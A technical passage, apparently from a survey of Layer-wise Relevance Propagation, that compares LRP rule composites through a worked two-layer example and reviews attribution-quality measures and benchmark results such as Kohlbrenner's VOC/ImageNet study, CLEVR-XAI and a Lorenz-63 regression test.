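| h_1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h_2 | −1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| h_3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.17 |

For class B, the hidden relevances are −2, 1 and 3, and the map is (−0.5, 1.67, 0.83). The next table compares this composite with other choices and lists the drop in each logit when one input at a time is set to zero. A negative drop means the logit rose. The last column gives the cosine between each map and these drops, first for A and then for B.

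| Upper rule, lower rule | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine between A and B | Cosine with output drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, LRP-0 | (6, −3, 1) | (−4, 5, 1) | −0.86 | 0.996, 0.999 |
| z+, z+ | (2, 0.8, 1.2) | (0.5, 0.83, 0.67) | 0.85 | 0.71, 0.42 |
| LRP-0, z+ | (2.5, 0.33, 1.17) | (−0.5, 1.67, 0.83) | 0.05 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| LRP-0, LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (3.5, −0.67, 1.17) | (−1.5, 2.67, 0.83) | −0.51 | 0.97, 0.99 |
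| z+, LRP-0 | (3.2, −0.8, 1.6) | (−0.5, 1.5, 1) | −0.17 | 0.96, 0.89 |
| Output drop | (5, −2, 1) | (−3, 4, 1) | −0.79 | |

With the z+ rule in both layers, the maps for A and B are already similar after two steps. Replacing z+ with LRP-0 in only the upper layer makes the maps almost orthogonal. So far, the example supports the standard composite.

LRP-0 in both layers comes much closer to the output drops because this network is nearly linear. It is off by only 1 for inputs 1 and 2 and exact for input 3. The errors arise because a ReLU outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. Without input 1, for example, the weighted sum of h_1 is −1 but its activation is 0, so A falls by 5 instead of 6. The drops happen to add up to the logits here, so conservation does not prevent a rule from matching them exactly.

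All five combinations also rank the inputs in the same order as the drops in output: 1, 3, 2 for class A and 2, 3, 1 for class B. A test based only on this ranking could not distinguish between the rules.

Neither order of the rules is clearly better here. The reversed composite, with the z+ rule above LRP-0, separates the classes slightly better than the standard one and is closer to the output drops for A, though not for B. At the hidden layer, however, it is clearly worse, since its relevance vectors for the two classes have a cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.29 when LRP-0 is the upper rule. The single layer of LRP-0 below then magnifies the remaining difference. In a deep network, several layers of the z+ rule at the top would leave little difference to magnify, and the many layers of LRP-0 below them would also amplify noise.

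The argument for composites therefore applies mainly to deep networks. For a small network, there is little reason to accept the loss of detail from the z+ rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, for instance, uses LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer of its ReLU network and relies on this relatively large value for smoothness.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues found a pattern in trained networks that fits this argument. They measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. On CaffeNet, the shallower network, uniform LRP-0 scored 48% and the uniform z+ rule scored 40%. On VGG-16, the order reversed, with 63% for LRP-0 and 70% for the z+ rule. They attribute LRP-0's poor result on VGG-16 to the network's greater depth, but the images also differed. The CaffeNet images often contained objects of several classes, which puts the z+ rule at a disadvantage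 because it tends to highlight all of them. The VGG-16 images had only one labelled class each. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the reversal is due to depth.

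## What counts as a better attribution

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared LRP-0 with the z+ rule by the share of relevance that falls inside an object's bounding box. This is one of many measures of attribution quality, and others can rank the same rules differently. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the measures into five groups: faithfulness, localisation, complexity, robustness and randomisation. The randomisation group includes tests of class discriminativity. Each group favours certain kinds of map by construction, so a high score in one is little evidence of a high score in another.

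### Faithfulness and the order of removal

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual test is pixel flipping, which replaces inputs with an uninformative value in order of relevance and records the output f after each step. The mean of these outputs is the area under the curve:

A = 1/(n + 1) · Σ_k f(x without the first k inputs),  k = 0, …, n

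If the most relevant inputs go first, the output should fall quickly, so a low area (A_MIF) is good. If the least relevant inputs go first, it should stay high for a long time, so a high area (A_LIF) is good. The difference combines the two orders:

ΔA = A_LIF − A_MIF

A random map has an expected ΔA of zero. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared both orders with a random one and found that the score fell fastest when the most relevant pixels came first.

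The most-relevant-first curve depends mainly on the top of the ranking, so a sparse positive map can do well on it. The z+ rule is at a disadvantage on the least-relevant-first curve, which depends on the bottom of the ranking. The rule can give zero relevance both to inputs that opposed the class and to inputs that had no influence, which leaves their order arbitrary.

Both curves use only the order of the relevance scores. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) defends this approach by arguing that the exact values in a relevance map often mean little individually. But LRP scores are supposed to be shares of the output, so their signs and sizes matter too.

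A test of order can miss relevance that has the wrong sign. In the two-layer network from the previous section, every combination of rules ranked the inputs 1, 3, 2 for class A. Setting the inputs to zero in that order gives logits of 4, −1, −1 and 0, and the reverse order gives 4, 6, 4 and 0. The areas are 0.5 and 3.5, so ΔA is 3 for every map, which is the highest score any order can get. Using the z+ rule in both layers gets this score too, even though it gives positive relevance to input 2, whose removal raises the logit.

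### Testing signs and sizes

Leave-one-out agreement compares each input's relevance with the drop in output when that input alone is removed. If the comparison uses rank correlation, it again tests how the inputs are ordered. Cosine similarity, used for the same network in the previous section, also takes signs into account.

Faithfulness correlation extends the idea to groups of inputs. It removes many random subsets S of a fixed size and computes the Pearson correlation between the relevance in each subset and the drop in output:

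corr_S ( Σ_{i in S} R_i , f(x) − f(x without S) )

This measure uses the spacing between scores as well as their order. However, adding the same constant to every score raises every subset's sum by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. A map with no negative values can therefore do as well on this measure as one with correct signs.

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and others, does penalise wrong signs and sizes. In a version for removals, it is the mean squared difference between the relevance removed and the drop in output:

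mean_S ( Σ_{i in S} R_i − [f(x) − f(x without S)] )²

The next table shows the measures for class A. The last two columns are computed by removing one input at a time. The true drops are 5, −2 and 1.

| Upper rule, lower rule | Map for A | ΔA | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, LRP-0 | (6, −3, 1) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| LRP-0, LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (3.5, −0.67, 1.17) | 3 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
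| LRP-0, z+ | (2.5, 0.33, 1.17) | 3 | 1.00 | 3.91 |
| z+, z+ | (2, 0.8, 1.2) | 3 | 0.99 | 5.63 |

Only infidelity clearly separates the maps. LRP-0 scores best on it in this nearly linear network, but infidelity also depends on scale, so LRP-ε with a large ε would score badly merely because it absorbs relevance.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

All these tests run the network on inputs with parts missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The output may then fall because grey patches disrupt the network's processing, not because the evidence it used is gone. Samek and colleagues saw a possible case with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image. Removing the pixels it ranked highest made the score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. They mention adversarial examples, small input changes that cause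 a network to make errors, and note that LRP did not have this problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that pixel flipping treats input features as independent, a flaw it shares with variants such as word deletion.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much the method of removal matters. It ranked several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling in the missing patches, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. When the most relevant patches were removed first, Integrated Gradients beat LRP if the gaps were filled from other training images, but the order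 reversed if a diffusion model filled them with plausible content.

Each set-up was judged by removing patches in random order and measuring the area under the resulting curve, R. A high R means the network still recognises the altered images. The diffusion model gave the highest values, but R also depended on how the network had been trained. One ResNet-50 remained confident when patches of average colour covered much of the image, while another did not. A person therefore can't tell by eye which images are unnatural to a given network.

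R also limits what each removal order can detect. The output is a probability, so the most-relevant-first area can be at most R below the random curve, and the least-relevant-first area at most 1 − R above it. One order is thus most informative when the other is least informative. Adding the two improvements over random removal cancels R:

(R − A_MIF) + (A_LIF − R) = ΔA

With ΔA, the 40 set-ups produced 7 rankings, which differed only by swaps between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders.

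This deals well with the problem of inconsistent rankings but only partly answers the original objection. R disappears from the formula, but both curves still come from altered images, so all 40 set-ups could share a bias. Blücher and colleagues also averaged the pixel scores within each patch, which lets noise of opposite signs cancel before the test begins. The test still favours methods that remove inputs the same way it does. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a patch over many combinations of other patches, scored 0.47 when they used the same inpainting as the test and 0.40 when they used average colours.

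People can also abuse the freedom to choose a set-up by picking one that makes a particular method look good. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change which explanation method does well, and proposes to rank the methods across many settings.

Other researchers avoid unnatural inputs by changing the network or the data. One approach removes the most relevant pixels from all the training images and retrains the network, but this tests a different network from the one being explained. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use synthetic images of birds whose body parts can be removed cleanly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train a language model on partly masked text, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. This is their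 own account of their model, and the approach does not help with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

### Why faithfulness criteria can disagree

Even if every removal were harmless, faithfulness criteria could still conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a criterion by three choices:

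- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs to run through the model
- the assessment, which states what response counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria by their comparisons, assessment, and aggregation. Most-relevant-first pixel flipping removes the top-ranked features from inputs, measures the drop in output, and takes the mean. Faithfulness correlation removes random subsets of features, pairs each drop in output with the relevance removed, and calculates the correlation across the pairs.

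They then prove that three of these criteria (infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency) can rank explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the top-ranked features are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, and should be low.

The example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The top two features of each map determine its sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

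| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features on their own produce almost none of the score. The example contains no noise or estimates, so better measurement could not remove the conflict between the criteria. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict is not caused by features that count against it.

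Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A map can be read as predicting the effect of each removal, ranking the features or selecting a few of them, and which reading to test depends on how people will use the map. They apply this to the reasons American lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If the joint effect is divided equally, each of its two causes gets 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either cause of the joint effect would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

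The proof relies on a function built for the purpose, so it shows that reversals are possible but not that they are common. Results from Blücher and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in practice comes from the removal set-up, and that a better measure can reduce this disagreement. The possibility of reversals still matters for LRP because conservation makes a map look like a list of shares of the model's output, while pixel flipping tests only how the map ranks the pixels.

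### Localisation, and maps that merely look right

Localisation measures compare the map with a region marked by people or known from the way the image was made. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' measure is the fraction of positive relevance inside the object's box:

μ = R_in / R_tot

An even map has a μ equal to the share of the image that the box covers, so large objects inflate the score. The weighted version corrects for this by using the areas of the image, S_tot, and of the box, S_in:

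μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in

An even map now scores 1 whatever the size of the box. But the highest possible score is S_tot / S_in, which is 10 for a box that covers a tenth of the image and 1.67 for one that covers 60%. An average of μ_w over many images therefore depends heavily on the small objects.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced two measures that use an exact outline of the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the outline divided by the total relevance. This is a true share only if the scores are non-negative, since a relevance of 8 inside and −2 outside would give 8/6, or 133%. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. It depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfect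 score requires every pixel of the object to outrank every pixel outside it.

Localisation measures favour smooth, positive maps. If a noisy map has relevance of 10 inside the box and 5 and −5 outside, μ is only 67%, although the relevance outside sums to zero. If the image contains one object, a map that outlines it whichever class is being explained also scores well. A sparse map can do well on relevance mass accuracy but badly on relevance rank accuracy, because it leaves much of the object without relevance.

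The more basic difficulty is that networks don't always use the object. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". A map is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a human viewer. A faithful map for the hillside would highlight the grass, which a viewer might take for an error in the explanation. Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict in this way when the model has learned something wrong, so someone who selects rules by how sensible the heatmaps look may reject rules whose maps would reveal the problem.

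On ordinary photographs, localisation partly measures plausibility. It comes closer to measuring faithfulness when the background carries no information, as in the computer-generated scenes that Arras and colleagues use. Even in those scenes, an object's outline shows where the evidence is but not which part of it the network relied on.

### Class discriminativity

The random-logit test uses a distance or similarity score to compare the map for the predicted class with the map for another class chosen at random. Rules that preserve negative relevance, especially in the upper layers, do better on it. In the two-layer network, LRP-0 throughout would do well and the z+ rule throughout would do badly.

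Comparing the maps for different classes can reveal a method that ignores the class, but a large difference doesn't show that the maps are correct, because a method that produced unrelated noise for each class would also pass. A photograph with several objects is more informative, because the relevance should move to the object whose class is being explained.

Arras and colleagues also question how much the maps for different classes should differ. Only the final layer of a standard classifier is specific to a class, so they find it unsurprising that the maps look similar. They consider class discriminativity a slightly overstated goal for networks trained on images with one object each. Similar maps are therefore not always a failure, but producing the same map for a class and its opposite still is.

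### Complexity and robustness

Complexity measures reward maps that concentrate relevance on few inputs. The Gini index measures inequality among the scores. Entropy first turns their sizes into proportions:

p_i = |R_i| / Σ_i′ |R_i′|  H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

H is zero if one pixel has all the relevance and highest if all pixels have equal amounts. The sign of the relevance has no effect. Sparse maps score better, and applying the flat rule to many layers worsens the score, but a map with all its relevance on the wrong pixel would still get a perfect score.

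Robustness is the stability of a map under small changes to the input. Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity measure the largest and the average change in the map over a sample of such perturbations. Smooth rules, such as the z+ rule and LRP-γ with a large γ, tend to score better on both. A map that never changed would be perfectly robust, but a faithful map may have to change when the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

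Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, put stability and sensitivity to the class into one formula. They place the maps of all classes side by side as the columns of a matrix, after dividing each map by its total. The matrix has singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how strongly it can magnify relevance in different directions. A small σ_1 indicates stability, and a large combined size of all the singular values indicates sensitivity to the class. Their score is the ratio

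√(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1

It equals 1 when all the columns are multiples of one another, as in the rank-1 limit of the z+ rule. Dividing by the totals is a weakness, because a class whose relevance sums to nearly zero gets a huge column that can dominate σ_1.

Maess and colleagues varied γ in the lower layers of VGG-16 and tested each value on 100 images. Raising γ made the maps more stable but less specific to the class. Their own score was best at γ = 0.04, whereas entropy was best at 0.3, as was pixel flipping when stopped after the top 5% of pixels. They describe the maps at 0.3 as free of noise but poor at distinguishing classes. On a network for handwritten digits, the best values were 0.04 for their score, 0.07 for pixel flipping and 0.10 for entropy. Calling one value of γ best therefore requires naming both the measure and the network.

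## What experiments with images and known answers show

Before 2019, the argument for composites was that their heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues wanted a measurement instead of this impression, so they used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Researchers have since used data with more certain answers, including computer-generated scenes, where the program behind each question also identifies the object it concerns, and a physical system with known equations. The results do not all favour the same rules.

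### Composites on photographs

Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs that often show objects of several classes. They ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each. They made an attribution map for every labelled class in an image, even if the network had predicted something else. This came to about 15,000 maps for VOC.

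The experiments tested four composites, all with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers used either the z+ rule or α2β1, with or without the flat rule in the first layer. The comparison methods were Guided Backprop and LRP-0, α2β1 and the z+ rule, each of these three rules applied to every layer. The ImageNet experiments also included PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of a neuron's input carries its signal. The comparison left out LRP-ε because its results were identical to those of LRP-0.

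The table gives μ, the share of positive relevance inside the object's box, and μ_w, which corrects for the size of the box.

| Method | VOC μ_w | VOC μ | ImageNet μ_w | ImageNet μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α2β1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, z+ | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, z+ and flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
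| Uniform LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Uniform α2β1 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Uniform z+ | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| PatternAttribution | – | – | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Even map | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On VOC, all four composites beat every other method on both measures. On ImageNet, the composite with α2β1 and the flat rule came first on both measures, but the other composites did less well. The composite with the z+ rule scored 0.690 on μ, below the uniform z+ rule, uniform α2β1, PatternAttribution and Guided Backprop. On μ_w it led uniform α2β1 by only 0.002, and the published averages include no measure of uncertainty.

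The two measures disagree because μ_w gives more weight to small objects. For boxes covering at most a quarter of the image, the z+ composite had a μ of 0.347 on ImageNet, compared with 0.306 for the uniform z+ rule and 0.312 for Guided Backprop. Since the composite still fell behind on the plain average, it must have done worse on large objects, though Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that all methods approach a perfect score once the box covers much more than half the image.

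A later version of the preprint labels two rows of the ImageNet results as uniform α2β1, one with a μ_w of 1.797 and one with 1.702. The October 2019 version has the same numbers but labels the 1.797 row as a composite. That label must be right, because the experiment included four composites and the later version names only three. Kohlbrenner and colleagues presented the work at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2020.

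### Which layers produced the gain

Some configurations differ only in the rules for their fully connected layers and others only in the rules for their convolutional layers, so comparing them can also show which layers the improvement came from. The next table gives the change in μ_w for each replacement, excluding the versions with the flat rule.

| Replacement | Rule in the other layers | VOC | ImageNet |
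|---|---|---|---|
| z+ by LRP-0 in the fully connected layers | z+ | +79% | +6% |
| α2β1 by LRP-0 in the fully connected layers | α2β1 | +34% | +6% |
| LRP-0 by z+ in the convolutional layers | LRP-0 | +25% | +27% |
| LRP-0 by α2β1 in the convolutional layers | LRP-0 | +16% | +33% |

Changing the rule for the convolutional layers helped on both datasets, while changing it for the fully connected layers helped a great deal on VOC but little on ImageNet. This fits the usual argument for composites, because a map must often distinguish between several classes to score well on VOC but rarely on ImageNet. The two networks also differ in depth, so the difference in images may not fully account for these results.

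Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning the parameters of its rules. The VOC results support this, but on ImageNet the two choices mattered about equally. Switching from a uniform rule to a composite added 0.095 to μ_w there, and switching from z+ to α2β1 added 0.093. The better value of α also depended on the dataset. Without the flat rule, the composite did better with z+ on VOC and with α2β1 on ImageNet.

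When the layers above used α2β1, the flat rule raised μ_w by 10% on VOC and 6% on ImageNet. When they used the z+ rule, it lowered the VOC score slightly and changed the ImageNet score by no more than 0.0001. The ImageNet result makes sense because the z+ rule and the flat rule both pass a neuron's relevance to the same patch of 3 × 3 pixels without changing its sign, so the total relevance inside a box can change only where a patch crosses the border.

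α2β1 behaves differently in the first layer. It turns a neuron's relevance of −1 into −2 for the positive contributions and +1 for the negative ones. Neurons that counted against the class can thus produce positive relevance at the pixels, including pixels in the background. The flat rule prevents this, which probably explains why it helped.

### The object and the evidence

Localisation can only test faithfulness if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that neither dataset is free of contextual bias, so they checked this by replacing everything either inside or outside the box with the average pixel values of the training set. They then recorded the change in the logit of the correct class. For a given covered area, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background, especially when the object was small.

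The check supports the claim that the object usually matters more than its surroundings, but the comparison is less direct because object size also differs. Each test covered the whole box or the whole background, so the same covered area could come from images with objects of different sizes. If 30% of the pixels are grey, either the box fills 30% of the image and is covered, or it fills 70% and the background is covered. Covering the background could then have little effect partly because the object left visible is so large.

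Even with a clean result, the map with the highest μ would not necessarily be the most faithful. Suppose the background supplies 20% of the evidence for a class. A faithful map would then put about 80% of its relevance on the object, but a map that put 95% there would score higher. One could test faithfulness with this data by comparing, for each image, the relevance inside each box with the drop in the logit when that box is covered, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues report only the average drops.

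Explaining the labelled class also adds some noise. VGG-16 had a top-5 accuracy of 90.1%, so for roughly one image in ten the correct class was not among its top five predictions. In those cases the network may not have recognised the object, and a faithful map need not highlight it.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also write that composites assign negative relevance precisely to features that contradict the class. Neither μ nor μ_w can be used to test this claim, because both ignore negative relevance. They support it only with example maps, such as the one for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

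Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that composites usually place more positive relevance on labelled objects, with a large gain when the picture contains several classes. Sarpong and Commey's claim that composites are more faithful than any single rule goes further than this experiment. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of convolutional networks in geoscience, reports that combining LRP-0 and LRP-αβ had become a suggested "best practice".

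### Questions with a known target

Arras and colleagues avoided informative backgrounds by generating their own images. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 pictures, each showing three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. The solids vary in colour, material, size and shape, and often overlap. A network has to answer questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

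Each question comes from a small program that works on a list of the objects in the scene. For this question, the program would narrow the list to objects that are tiny, cyan and spherical, check that exactly one remains, and look up its material. So the program gives both the correct answer and the object it depends on. To find that object's pixels, Arras and colleagues rendered the scene a second time, without lighting and with each object in its own colour.

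The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions with one target object and 100,000 complex ones that may compare or count objects. Complex questions have no single correct mask. The narrowest mask includes only the objects that the program had to identify uniquely, and a wider one includes every object selected at any step after the start.

Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, which pairs up locations in the output of its four convolutional layers. Each pair, together with an encoding of the question, passes through four fully connected layers. The network sums the results and passes them to a classifier with three more fully connected layers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues chose the settings of each explanation method using the questions it answered correctly.

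They tried LRP with one rule throughout and with several mixtures, and tested the flat, w² and z^B rules at the pixels.

| LRP configuration | Result on simple questions |
|---|---|
| z+ in all hidden layers, z^B at the pixels | best |
| LRP-ε in the three classifier layers, z+ below, z^B at the pixels | equal or slightly worse |
| z+ in every layer, including the first | slightly worse |
| LRP-ε in all fully connected layers, z+ in the convolutional layers | consistently worse |
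| LRP-ε in every layer, ε = 0.001 | very poor |

The arrangement that deep Taylor decomposition recommends scored best. It differs from using the z+ rule in every layer only at the pixels, where it applies a special rule. That change raised the share of relevance on the target from 0.80 to 0.85 and the rank accuracy from 0.69 to 0.72.

The result for LRP-ε in all fully connected layers shows that layer type alone is not a reliable guide to choosing a rule. The four layers that process pairs of locations are fully connected, but they lie in the middle of the network and apply the same weights to every pair, as a convolution does to every patch. Using LRP-ε in them, as in the top layers of VGG-16, made the maps worse, whereas using it only in the final classifier did little or no harm.

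LRP-ε had worked well on text classifiers and recurrent networks. Arras and colleagues suggest that its failure here is related to the spatial structure of vision networks.

### How LRP compared with other methods

The next table gives mean mass accuracy (the share of relevance inside the mask) and mean rank accuracy (the share of top-ranked pixels inside it) on simple questions. A map that spread relevance evenly over the image would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03, because the average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels.

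| Method | Mass on the target | Rank on the target | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best configuration | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

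SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to their gradients and enlarges the result. LRP and Integrated Gradients both put almost none of their relevance on the background, but LRP was better at finding the right object.

Several checks support the choice of masks. LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network was almost certain of its answer. It reached 0.87 on questions about colour, where the answer can only come from the object itself, and there the composite with LRP-ε in the classifier matched the best-scoring method. On complex questions with the narrowest mask, LRP scored 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the z+ rule in every layer and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients.

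The comparison shows each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings on the same simple questions they used for the scores, and the complex questions use the same images. The settings mattered a great deal for some methods. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. A user who has no masks to tune against may therefore get quite different results.

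LRP gives each pixel three scores, one per colour channel, but the measures need one non-negative number. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the scores and reported the best for each method. For LRP's mass accuracy, the best was the sum of the squared scores. Squaring favours maps with a few strong peaks. Suppose two pixels on the object have a relevance of 3 each and four background pixels have 1 each. The object has 60% of the relevance before squaring and 82% after. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the answer's logit went to the target.

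Squaring also removes the sign, so a map that gave the target strong negative relevance would score as well as one that gave it strong positive relevance. Preserving negative relevance therefore gives LRP-ε no advantage in these scores.

### Why the z+ rule won here and lost on VOC

The uniform z+ rule ranked last among the LRP variants on VOC, but nearly the same setup ranked first on CLEVR-XAI. The tasks differ in how the network selects an object. On VOC, only the weights into the logits distinguish two classes in the same photograph, so the uniform z+ rule tends to highlight both objects.

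In the Relation Network, the question can direct relevance to the right object. Sixt and Landgraf gave this as the reason their maps looked the same for right and wrong answers. "Metal" and "rubber" are also competing answers about the same sphere, so a map for either may correctly highlight it. Unlike VOC, which tests whether a map follows the class, CLEVR-XAI therefore tests whether it follows the question.

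When the network answers wrongly, the mask may not mark the object it used. In one example, the question was about the colour of a yellow rubber ball, but the network answered "brown" and the maps highlighted a small brown cylinder nearby. Every method scored 0.0 on the ball, although the maps had probably identified the object that the network used. In another example, the network answered "brown" for a red ball, and LRP put 0.88 of its pooled relevance on the ball, so the network seems to have found the right object but misclassified its colour.

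Arras and colleagues excluded wrong answers from the scores for this reason. Even for correct answers, the masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape. A map that faithfully included those shadows would score lower.

### Known equations and signed effects

The masks in CLEVR-XAI mark where the evidence lies but not whether it raised or lowered the output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, from August 2026, covers this gap with the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

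dx/dt = 10 (y − x)
dy/dt = x (28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3) z

Higgs and his co-authors trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the state of the system 0.25 time units ahead. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999 on test data. The equations also determine how much a small change in each starting variable i changes each forecast variable o. Multiplying this derivative by the starting value gives a reference attribution:

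T_oi = x_i · ∂x_o(t + 0.25) / ∂x_i(t)

The formula has the same form as gradient × input, but the derivative comes from the physics, not the network.

The study compared three versions of LRP. One used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two changed only the penultimate layer, one to LRP-γ and the other to the z+ rule. The next table gives each version's correlation with gradient × input over 500 states and all nine input-output pairs.

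| Rule in the penultimate layer | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| z+ | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Using the z+ rule in just one layer changed the attributions considerably. For all methods except the version with the z+ rule, the absolute values of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical reference of the matching type.

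The third equation helps explain why signs matter in such a system. At x = y = 10 and z = 30, the product xy adds 100 to the rate of change of z, and the last term subtracts 80. An explanation that counted only positive terms would leave out z, although z cancels most of the growth. The z+ rule discards opposing contributions in the same way, though it works on neurons rather than on the terms of the equation. The study advises against the rule when the predicted quantity can be positive or negative, but notes that such rules may suit other goals, such as finding what drives a heatwave or heavy rainfall.

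The ranking of the three rules was largely predictable. Uniform LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input in such a network, so a small change to LRP-0 should stay close to a reference of that form. The study therefore treats each reference as the truth only for the type of method it matches. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed better with another physical reference, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline. Even when the equations are known, there is no single correct attribution, because the user must still decide what the attribution should measure.

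An attribution can also disagree with the physics because of what the network learned. In the study, agreement was worst in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well without learning the right dependence on each variable. An attribution that faithfully described such a network would differ from the physical reference. The correlations with gradient × input avoid this problem because both attributions come from the same network, but they measure how similar the attributions are rather than whether they are correct.

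With only three hidden layers, the network is too shallow to test the benefits of composites, but the experiment does measure how much the z+ rule can harm attributions when opposing effects matter. This is relevant to the standard image composite, which researchers have also used for regression. In a 2025 study that Higgs and his co-authors review, Hoffman and others forecast Arctic sea ice velocity and used the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε elsewhere. Their maps highlighted known drivers such as wind, but that alone doesn't show whether inputs that slowed the ice received the right sign.

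## Whether composites still depend on the top layers

Most composites still use rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers, so it is unclear how much the class being explained affects the relevance map at the pixels. The best-known test is to randomise the top layers' weights and see whether the map changes.

### The weight-randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a saliency map for a trained network. They then randomise the top layer, recompute the map for the same image, and repeat this for each layer below until no trained weights remain. In a second version, they randomise a single layer and leave the others intact. They compare the maps by rank correlation, with and without signs, by the structural similarity index (SSIM), and by a measure based on edge directions.

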